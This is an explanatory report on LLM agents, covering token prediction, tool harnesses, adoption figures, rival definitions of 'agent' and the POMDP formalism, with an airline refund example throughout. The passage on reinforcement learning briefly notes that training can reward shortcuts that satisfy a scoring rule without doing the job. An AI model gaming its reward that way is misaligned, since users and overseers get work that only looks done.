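# LLM agents: definition, tool use, perception and reliability

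## From a model that answers to a system that acts

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by using other software in a loop. The model receives a goal, picks an action such as a database lookup, gets the result back as text and picks the next action, until it finishes the task or the run stops. Chatbots that only answer questions use the same kind of model. Companies sell agents that write software, prepare reports and operate a computer for their users. Much of the practical argument about agents concerns reliability, or how consistently an agent does what the user asked for.

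### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, define as "the basic unit of information read and generated by most AI models". In English a token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and averages roughly three-quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of two hundred words takes some 270 of these passes. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each pass:

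P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token the model produces becomes input for the tokens after it, so a wrong word early in a reply can cause more errors later.

The probabilities come from a neural network, and developers set its numerical parameters, called weights, by training it. They first run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A model with only this training may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human judgements about which of two replies is better. Neither stage connects the model to anything outside it, so it only produces text, which someone else has to act on.

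The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. On an airline's website, that includes the customer's message and, usually out of the customer's sight, the airline's instructions and perhaps its refund rules. The context window is the text (and for many models the images) that the model can take into account when it produces its next output, up to a maximum size. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could take in 2,048 tokens, about three pages. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agents, lists a window of a million tokens among the distinguishing features of Google's Gemini models.

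A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use, so all it has to go on about this particular customer is the text in the window. If the booking reference is missing from that text, the model cannot use it, although it can easily produce a string that looks like a booking reference. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) counts finite windows among the basic limits of agents because they restrict how much of its history and surroundings an agent can process.

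The same prompt can give different replies. The software normally draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, a procedure known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, then at temperature T its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose an airline's chatbot has written "Your refund should arrive within" and only three continuations are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

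| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| ten | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| five | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

Nearly every customer reads "seven" at low temperature, but only about half do at high temperature. As T approaches zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the reply should in theory never vary, though hosted models still show some variation in practice. In a chat, one draw often matters little, but when the text is an instruction to other software, the drawn token may be a digit in a booking number.

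One trial is weak evidence of a model's ability because outputs vary and tasks differ in difficulty. Researchers therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass. A reply to a question about refund policy might be compared with a reference answer. Scoring a request to cancel a flight would involve checking the database afterwards to confirm that the right booking is gone and the correct refund has been issued. The measured success rate is an estimate with a margin of error. If a model passes 80 of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the underlying rate could plausibly lie between 72% and 88%. If a second model passed 83 of another 100 tasks of the same kind, that would be weak evidence that it is better.

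### Two messages to an airline

A customer types "What is your refund policy?" into an airline's chat window. The airline's software puts the question and the policy into a prompt, and the model writes a paragraph in reply. This is single-turn use, in which the model answers one prompt and takes no action on an environment. The answer may be wrong, and a customer who relies on it may lose money, but the exchange does not change the airline's records.

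Another customer types, "Cancel my Friday flight and refund me." Text alone can't fulfil this request. Someone or something has to find the booking, which may be one of two flights on Friday, and check the fare rules to see whether the customer gets cash, a voucher or nothing. Then they have to update the reservations database and pay any cash refund to a card. A model with no connection to the database can write "I have cancelled your flight and your refund is on its way" as fluently as it wrote the paragraph on policy, but the sentence would be false.

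The harness is the software that connects the model to tools, which are functions outside the model, such as one that fetches a booking by its reference. The model writes a request for a tool in a set format, the harness runs the function and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. Sander and colleagues regard tools as a key difference between agentic systems and bare language models. Their taxonomy does not require a different model for tool use, since a model can often use a new tool from a description in the prompt, though models specially trained in tool use do well.

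So the same model weights can produce both replies to the airline's customers, but the tasks differ. The refund depends on the fare, which the model can't see until it retrieves the booking, so nobody could write the complete answer at the start. The actions are also harder to take back than a sentence. If the model cancels the wrong Friday flight, the airline may have sold the seat to someone else by the time the customer notices.

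### How models came to be used this way

According to Chowa and colleagues, early applications used language models mainly to generate text or as components for understanding text inside larger programs. One of the first prominent steps beyond that was WebGPT, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2021. They gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser, with commands to search, follow a link, scroll and quote a passage. They trained it on demonstrations by people who had used the same browser to answer questions, and on human comparisons of answers. Judges preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. WebGPT browsed only to improve its answers and changed nothing on the pages it visited.

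ReAct, which researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, a pattern that many later agents follow. Toolformer, from Meta in February 2023, dealt with the narrower problem of when a model should call a tool. The researchers had a model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into ordinary text. They kept the calls whose results made the next tokens easier to predict, then trained the model on the resulting text. Reflexion, later in 2023, had an agent write notes on a failed attempt and read them before trying again. A review by Chowa and colleagues groups these three as systems that showed models operating in decision loops with planning, memory and tool use. That description fits Toolformer less well, because it made isolated calls while writing and could not feed the result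 of one tool into another. The review also reports that single-agent systems often struggled in changing environments, where they had to track context, draw on external memory and adapt their use of tools at the same time.

These systems relied largely on prompting or on examples of what to do. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights so that outputs like those that earned high rewards become more probable. Developers need a way to score the result, but the model can find the sequence of actions by trial and error. Programming suits this method because automatic tests can score a program without a human reader. For the airline, a developer could build a mock reservations system, let the model attempt thousands of cancellations in it, and reward the attempts that cancel the right flight and refund the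 right sum. Each attempt may contain dozens of tool calls with a single reward at the end. Training therefore reinforces behavior that makes the reward more likely, which includes recovering from a failed lookup but also taking shortcuts that satisfy the scoring rule without doing the job. By 2025 this was an established way to train commercial models for long tasks. OpenAI described using it for the agent behind its "deep research" feature, which browses the web and writes reports, and for its o3 model's use of tools.

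### Agents in use in late 2026

OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line programming tool. It had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In July the company launched ChatGPT Work, which carries out multi-step tasks for programmers and non-programmers alike. Within two weeks the two products together had passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September the total was above 35 million, a figure that OpenAI announced at its developer conference and the Chinese technology site IT Home reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include people who use the products for free.

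They are also small compared with the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported for all its products. Agent users were about 3% of that total, so most people who use OpenAI's models still seem to use them mainly for conversation. But people who take up agents use them heavily, so agents account for a larger share of the text the models produce than of the users. Johnston and colleagues, most of them OpenAI staff, compared Codex with ChatGPT in three groups over the 28 days to mid-June 2026.

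| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and enterprise accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own workers | almost all | 99.8% |

OpenAI's workers are not typical of office workers, because they know the models well, face no usage limits and often work closely with the systems under development.

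Software is still the main use. In all three groups, the most common requests to Codex involved writing code, understanding or checking existing code, and running the systems around it. Office work is growing faster. About a fifth of Codex users in June were what OpenAI calls knowledge workers, who mostly used it to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations, contracts and similar documents. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, shows a similar pattern in a sample of 1.2 million anonymised sessions. According to *Anthropic推Claude Cowork AI 用户多用于业务辅助任务* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi (中财网), 33.4% of users used it for business processes and operations, such as merging scattered information into a report or drawing up an onboarding checklist. Another 16.4% used it for slides, drafts and proposals.

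People are also giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues had an automated classifier read a sample of requests from individual Codex users and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 35.4% of users made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more; in May 2026, 70.2% did. For tasks of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These estimates describe what users asked for, not whether Codex finished the work or did it correctly.

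Agent adoption is higher at larger companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The functions respondents named most often were IT, knowledge management and software engineering. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of the 1,106 employed American adults surveyed said that AI now handled at least one task they used to pass to a colleague or contractor, though the question covered AI of every kind, not only agents.

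Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote, and staff have begun building tools to keep track of it.

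Nearly all of these figures depend on which products a company or survey calls agents, and the products overlap. Johnston and colleagues counted at least one call to an external tool in 60.3% of exchanges with Codex and 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT in the week before June 11, 2026.

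## What counts as an agent

Companies, researchers and governments use the word "agent" for different sets of systems. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) describes collecting 211 definitions on Twitter and having a language model sort them into 13 groups. The problem predates language models. In the 1990s the computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers much as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI researchers. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers, compares the disagreement over definitions to the long dispute over the meaning of privacy. The government of Singapore, in a January 2026 framework, acknowledged the lack of consensus and instead listed common features: agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several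 steps, towards a goal the user defines.

### Definitions from before language models

The broadest definition comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through actuators. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A program may take in keystrokes and files, and act by displaying text or saving files. Neither a music box nor a rain gauge qualifies, because the music box has no sensors and plays the same tune whatever happens around it, and the rain gauge has no actuators.

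Almost all software passes both tests. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every program is an agent if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting. Russell and Norvig accept much of this. They write that even a pocket calculator could count as an agent that displays 4 on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this view would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

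Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set a higher bar in 1995, with four properties:

- Autonomy: the system acts without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. A remote-controlled toy car fails.
- Reactivity: it perceives changes in its environment and responds in time. A program that reads its input once, at the start, fails.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards a goal. A program that only replies when someone writes to it fails.
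- Social ability: it interacts with other agents or with people. A thermostat fails, at least if social ability means more than exchanging signals.

In his 1999 book chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge required the last three properties only of a narrower class, the *intelligent* agent. A plain agent needed only to be a computer system capable of "autonomous action in this environment in order to meet its design objectives". A thermostat meets this definition, and so does a small program that monitors a mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives.

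To separate agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser define an agent as a system "situated within and a part of an environment". It perceives and changes that environment "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. Whether a system is an agent depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark. A payroll program is not an agent because it runs once and then waits to be called again, and because its output does not normally change its next input. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the writer types might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accept as a drawback of having any definition.

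### Definitions for systems built on language models

In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divided systems built on language models into workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The distinction depends on who decides the next step. If a programmer decided it when writing the code, the system is a workflow, however many times it calls a model.

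An airline could build its refund service as a workflow or as an agent. In a workflow, one model call might sort each message into "refund", "baggage" or "other". For a refund, ordinary code would then fetch the customer's booking, apply the fare rules and issue the payment, and a second model call would write the reply. Every request follows a path the programmer wrote in advance. If the programmer did not foresee a customer with two flights on Friday, that customer gets the wrong flight cancelled or an error message. An agent with the same tools could retrieve both bookings and ask which one to cancel. It could also do something that no programmer would have written. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the steps beforehand. It advises developers to use neither when a single model call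 is enough.

Willison offers the shortest definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." This excludes thermostats, which have no language model, and models that only write, which have no tools. "In a loop" means that the results of tool calls go back to the model, which can then request more, so a system that fetches information once and answers does not qualify. "To achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because in some products one model sets goals for others. The definition does not require long-term memory either. The record of earlier steps in the context window already works as short-term memory, and a developer can add more memory through extra tools. Anthropic's Hannah Moran had used nearly the same words, "models using tools in a loop", at a workshop in May 2025, according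 to Willison's notes.

OpenAI has used several definitions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described agents in January 2025 as systems that "can do work for you independently". That October, the company's press material used the wording "can do work independently on behalf of the user", which Willison criticised as vague. "Independently" excludes software that needs a person at every step, and "on behalf of the user" excludes a computer virus, which Franklin and Graesser count as a software agent. But the definition doesn't require a model, a tool or a loop, so it also covers a program that backs up a laptop every night. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* adds planning, deciding and adapting mid-task, within limits that people set.

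The company's advice to programmers is more exact. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* requires that a language model manage the execution of the task, including recognising when it is complete, and select tools according to the current state of the work. The guide explicitly excludes simple chatbots, single-turn uses and sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. OpenAI uses "workflow" to mean the series of steps a job requires, whoever chooses them, so an agent carries out workflows. Anthropic uses the word for the alternative to an agent, a system that calls a language model at points a programmer fixed in advance, and this report follows Anthropic's usage from here on.

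Other definitions set a standard of performance. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an October 2025 interview that an agent should be thought of as "almost like an employee or an intern", and that agents in this sense did not yet work. Willison replied that coding agents which run tools in a loop had already arrived. Both could be right, since only Karpathy's definition requires a system to be that capable before it counts as an agent.

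### Eight borderline cases

Some of the cases below need explaining. In one-time document retrieval, a system searches a collection with the user's question, pastes the best passages into the prompt and has the model answer. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before answering. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, reads and edits files, runs the program and looks at the results. In a team of agents, one model typically divides a task and hands the parts to others.

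| Case | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings | Franklin and Graesser | Anthropic | Willison | OpenAI's developer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Plain chatbot | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Retrieves documents once, then answers | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Fixed workflow with model calls | yes | unclear | unclear | no | no | no |
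| Chatbot that makes one tool call | yes | unclear | unclear | no | unclear | yes |
| Reasoning model without tools | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Coding agent | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Team of agents | yes | yes | yes | unclear | yes | yes |

Franklin and Graesser classify the thermostat themselves, and OpenAI does the same for the plain chatbot. Most of the other classifications come from applying the stated conditions, and a reader could dispute several of them.

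Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the definition. Older definitions belong to general theories that also cover animals and robots. A textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, for example, lists worms, dogs, thermostats, companies and countries as agents. Newer definitions are for developers deciding what to build around a language model.

A plain chatbot qualifies as an agent only if displaying text on a screen counts as acting on its environment. Franklin and Graesser require that an agent's output not depend on someone else to interpret and use it, but a chatbot's reply has no effect until someone reads it. This difference also affects how harm occurs. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for example by running malicious code a model has written, whereas an agent can break into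 a website directly.

A system that retrieves documents once is close to being an agent. Its code always runs one search, before the model has produced anything. If the user asks about refunds and the search returns passages about baggage, the model has to answer from them anyway. If the developer lets the model write its own queries and search again, the system becomes an agent by Willison's definition, and the change may take only a few lines of code.

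The dispute over workflows involves two meanings of autonomy. For Wooldridge, a system is autonomous if it acts without intervention by people or other systems. For Russell and Norvig, it lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. They give the example of a dung beetle that loses the ball of dung it is carrying but still goes through the motions of plugging its nest with it. The beetle acts without intervention, but it follows a plan that evolution fixed in advance. A workflow that reads complaints every night and issues vouchers also follows a fixed plan. It may run for months without human intervention, and its replies may bring in new complaints for it to read, so it comes close to meeting the conditions of the 1990s. Anthropic and OpenAI exclude it because the model never chooses the next step. The same is true of some workflows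 with loops. In what Anthropic calls the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call drafts a text and another criticises it, repeatedly, but the code fixes the order of the calls.

Sources disagree about whether giving a model tools is enough to make it an agent. Anthropic calls such a model an "augmented LLM" and treats it as the building block of both workflows and agents, and Willison has objected to calling that alone an agent. Yet the first code example in OpenAI's guide is a "Weather agent" with a single tool. A chatbot that chooses to look up the weather once and then answers could be judged by what it did in that run or by what its design allows. The design is the better test, because the chatbot may run on the same loop as a coding agent and have stopped after one call. It would be odd if a product became an agent only when somebody gave it a hard request.

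A reasoning model without tools has a loop of a sort, because it can review and correct its own working, but it gets no feedback from outside the model. If it interprets a customer's request as being about the morning flight when the booking is for the evening, more reasoning cannot reveal the error. Anthropic considers it crucial for an agent to get "ground truth" from the environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call.

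When agents work in teams, it can be unclear how to count them. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looked after the files on a Unix computer. It had separate parts for wandering through directories, compressing files, backing them up and going to sleep when the machine was busy. Each part sensed and acted for itself, so Sumpy was both one agent and four. Anthropic has used different terms for similar designs. *Building effective agents* classifies as a workflow a pattern in which a central model breaks up a task and delegates the pieces, even though the model decides at run time what the pieces are. In June 2025 the company described its Research product, in which a lead model also delegates, as several agents working together. One difference is that the helpers in Research run their own searches in a loop. A buyer therefore learns little from the number of agents in a product.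 Boris Mann, whom Willison quotes, thinks the phrase "11 AI agents" means about as much as "11 browser tabs".

### Agency as a matter of degree

Some researchers have given up on a yes-or-no answer. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

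- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

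Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, pick and read the papers, and write the document, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. They distinguish agency from autonomy, which they consider closest to directness of impact, one of their four characteristics of agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so in this account they have autonomy without agency. However, the four characteristics have no units, and Chan and colleagues give no rule for weighing them against each other. It is therefore unclear which of two systems has more agency if one plans further ahead and the other acts more directly.

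In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven earlier definitions, including those of Russell and Norvig, Franklin and Graesser, and Wooldridge. From these they drew out four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction, and its levels follow the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. Goal complexity is how intricate a goal the system can form or pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. In the table, the principal is the person or organisation for whom the system acts.

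| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, by a fairly direct route | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must stay ready to take over | One goal, by a more complex sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
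| 3 | Does most tasks alone; the principal makes critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks with no oversight or control | Also generates goals of its own, without limit | Every human cognitive task |

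Efficacy combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people, who have to interpret its output or act on it.

| Effect on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

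The first four rows below give Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores for systems including Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless car. The last row applies their levels to a coding agent of late 2026.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
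| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 3 or 4 | at least 3 | 4 | at least 3 |

A coding agent that edits files and runs tests on its own, but asks before publishing anything, is at level 3 for autonomy. If its user lets it act without asking inside a sealed-off copy of the project, it is at level 4, even though the model is the same. It is at level 4 for goal complexity because repairing a large program requires ordering many subgoals, such as reproducing the fault, finding the cause and keeping other features working. It is at least at level 3 for generality because people also use such agents to make spreadsheets and reports.

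Efficacy is harder to score. A coding agent with access to a company's live database can delete it. None of the three columns fits this case, because the database is not a simulation, the deletion needs no human intermediary, and the agent touches no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty with Claude. They gave it a 3 because it acts mainly in a mediated environment but can affect the world more directly by calling other software. They present the matrix as a first approximation and suggest that considering speed, scale and reversibility might improve it.

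The graded account describes the variety of systems better than a yes-or-no definition. The Waymo car has more autonomy than Claude and less generality, which a single label would hide. But the account separates a plain chatbot from a model with tools by only one level on three dimensions and not at all on the fourth, whereas nearly every definition for developers counts only the model with tools as an agent. The scores also depend on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, a level that requires breaking a goal into subgoals, although they write that it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough. They also keep a threshold, since they do not count a system as an agent if it has no goal or cannot influence an environment.

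### How the AI Agent Index drew its line

Anyone who wants to count agents has to turn degrees back into a yes or no. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, did this for products on the market at the end of 2025. They declined to choose among the existing definitions and built a test from the properties in Chan and colleagues and in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. A product had to meet all four of these conditions:

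| Property | What the Index required |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale |
| Goal complexity | Reliably capable of at least three tool calls on its own, from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer, and the ability to choose tools |
| Generality | Copes with underspecified instructions and adapts to new tasks |

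The product also had to meet at least one of three criteria for significance: public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for open-source projects), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry safety or transparency groups. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills and general in purpose. Of 95 candidates, 30 passed. Twelve were chat applications with extensive tools, five operated a browser, phone or desktop computer, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks.

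These rules settle some cases that the definitions leave unclear. They exclude the chatbot that can make only one tool call, because it cannot make three. But they also add distinctions that are not in the definitions. A system that ran fifty searches and wrote up the results, but could not change anything on a computer, would be an agent under Willison's definition but would not meet the Index's requirement for write access. GitHub Copilot is absent because the Index excludes tools that only write code, a criterion unrelated to whether it is an agent. The thirteen business platforms are typically workflow builders in which a user draws a fixed sequence of steps and places agents at some of them, so much of the Index consists of products that are both workflows and agents in Anthropic's terms. Staufer and colleagues also worked from public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments,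 so "reliably capable" rests largely on what developers disclosed.

### Whether an agent needs goals of its own

In ordinary speech, a person with agency forms intentions and acts on them. Willison observes that people set their own goals and are accountable for the results, while AI agents do neither. On this view, a system that only pursues goals someone typed into it is a complex tool.

Franklin and Graesser note that "agent" also ordinarily means someone who acts in place of another, with permission. An estate agent, for example, sells a client's house because the client wants it sold. Chan and colleagues build on the economic theory of this relationship, in which a principal delegates a task without explaining how to do it, and the agent has different information and incentives from the principal. Even Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" covers goals that a designer built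 in.

A system that is given a goal still has to work out much of what to do. The request "Cancel my Friday flight and refund me" doesn't include an instruction to read the fare rules, so an agent that reads them has adopted a subgoal that nobody gave it. On this view, systems differ in how high up the chain of goals they begin to set their own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly put systems that generate their own goals at the top of a scale, but don't require this of every agent.

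The requirement that an agent have a given goal may also be too easy to meet. Wooldridge points out that any procedure in an ordinary programming language has a goal, namely the effect its author intended. The procedure is written on the assumption that nothing relevant will change while it runs and that its goal will stay worth achieving. An agent differs because it can find out when these assumptions fail and do something else. So the loop and the choice of actions within it, more than the goal, distinguish agents from ordinary programs.

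Critics worry that calling software an agent lets its makers escape responsibility. Chan and colleagues reply that agency and responsibility are separate, since an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes. Their definition requires only that a system behave "as if" it had an objective. Staufer and colleagues similarly use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying consciousness or intent. Whether software has intentions of its own could matter a great deal in deciding who should pay for a wrongly cancelled flight. But a goal given to the software is enough for measuring how often it cancels the right flight, and is an advantage because it supplies the standard for judging the result.

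### Whether the agent is the model or the whole system

Developers often describe the model as the agent. The phrase "models using tools in a loop" has the model as its subject, and Anthropic observes that the rest of an agent is often straightforward to program. The model's weights produce the choices. Reinforcement learning offers a principled version of this view. Its standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker and the environment as everything outside it. Applied strictly, this definition would put the harness and the tools in the environment.

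Other definitions include the whole system. Russell and Norvig write "agent = architecture + program", where the architecture is the computing device with its sensors and actuators. OpenAI's guide lists a model, tools and instructions as the components of an agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) defines LLM agents as language models combined with software scaffolding, such as tools, communication protocols and memory systems. A model needs such scaffolding to take actions like cancelling a flight.

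Developers can sometimes fix an agent's errors by changing the harness and leaving the model alone, which supports the wider view. When Anthropic was building an agent to repair software, one tool accepted file locations relative to the current folder, and the model kept getting them wrong after the agent had moved to another folder. The developers changed the tool to require full locations, and the model then used it flawlessly. They report spending more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. This is one company's account of one project, but the error would be hard to attribute to the model alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue more generally that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment.

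Someone comparing two models would still want to hold the harness constant. A customer of the airline can't isolate the model in this way, because the refund depends on the model, the tools and the permissions together. A success rate therefore applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and changing either can change the rate.

### The definition used from here on

In this report, an LLM agent is a language model together with its harness, choosing actions in a loop to pursue a goal set by a person or another program. The actions need not change anything, so a research assistant that only searches, reads and reports can be an agent. A chatbot that stopped after one tool call counts if its harness would have let it continue. A reasoning model without tools does not count, and neither does a fixed workflow, though one of the workflow's steps may hand over to an agent. A team counts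 as one agent pursuing the user's goal, and each member that runs its own loop is also an agent pursuing its assigned part of that goal. The definition sets no minimum level of competence, so a system that cancels the wrong flight every time is still an agent.

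## The loop of observation, decision and action

Each pass through an LLM agent's loop is one step. Researchers usually formalise the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model from operations research.

### The formal model

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains the idea with a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot has a map, but its motors sometimes overshoot and its sensors can mistake a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but be unable to tell whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. Because it can't perceive its position directly, it has to choose each move based on what it has done and sensed so far.

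In symbols, at step t:

- sₜ is the hidden state, meaning everything about the world that matters to the task.
- oₜ is the observation, the part of the world that the agent gets to see.
- aₜ is the action.
- hₜ is the history: hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).
- π is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given the history.

One pass through the loop then consists of three draws, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

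aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ₊₁ ~ O(· | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the new state produces an observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A POMDP also has a reward function that scores actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. LLM agents usually have a reward only in training and testing.

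A small example shows why the policy needs the whole history. Kaelbling and colleagues put a robot in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to go east. This works 90% of the time; otherwise it goes west, or stays put if a wall is in the way. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 10%, 45% and 45%. If it tries to go east again and still doesn't see the goal, they are 10%, 16% and 74%. Both observations were the same, yet the robot now has good reason to turn round and go west. Kaelbling and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. A correctly computed belief state contains everything useful in the history.

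### The same symbols in an LLM agent

| Symbol | In an LLM agent | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| State s | Whatever matters to the task, seen or unseen | The reservations database, and what the customer wants |
| Observation o | What the harness adds to the context window after an action | A booking record, an error message or the customer's reply |
| Action a | The tool call or message that the model writes | A lookup, a question, a cancellation |
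| History h | The contents of the context window | The request and all the steps so far |
| Policy π | The model with its prompt and sampling settings | The same model under the airline's instructions |

The airline column follows *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), which applies the formal model to *τ-bench* (2024). In this benchmark, agents serve the customers of a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The hidden state consists of the database and the customer. The agent can query the database, but only the customer can tell it which flight they mean.

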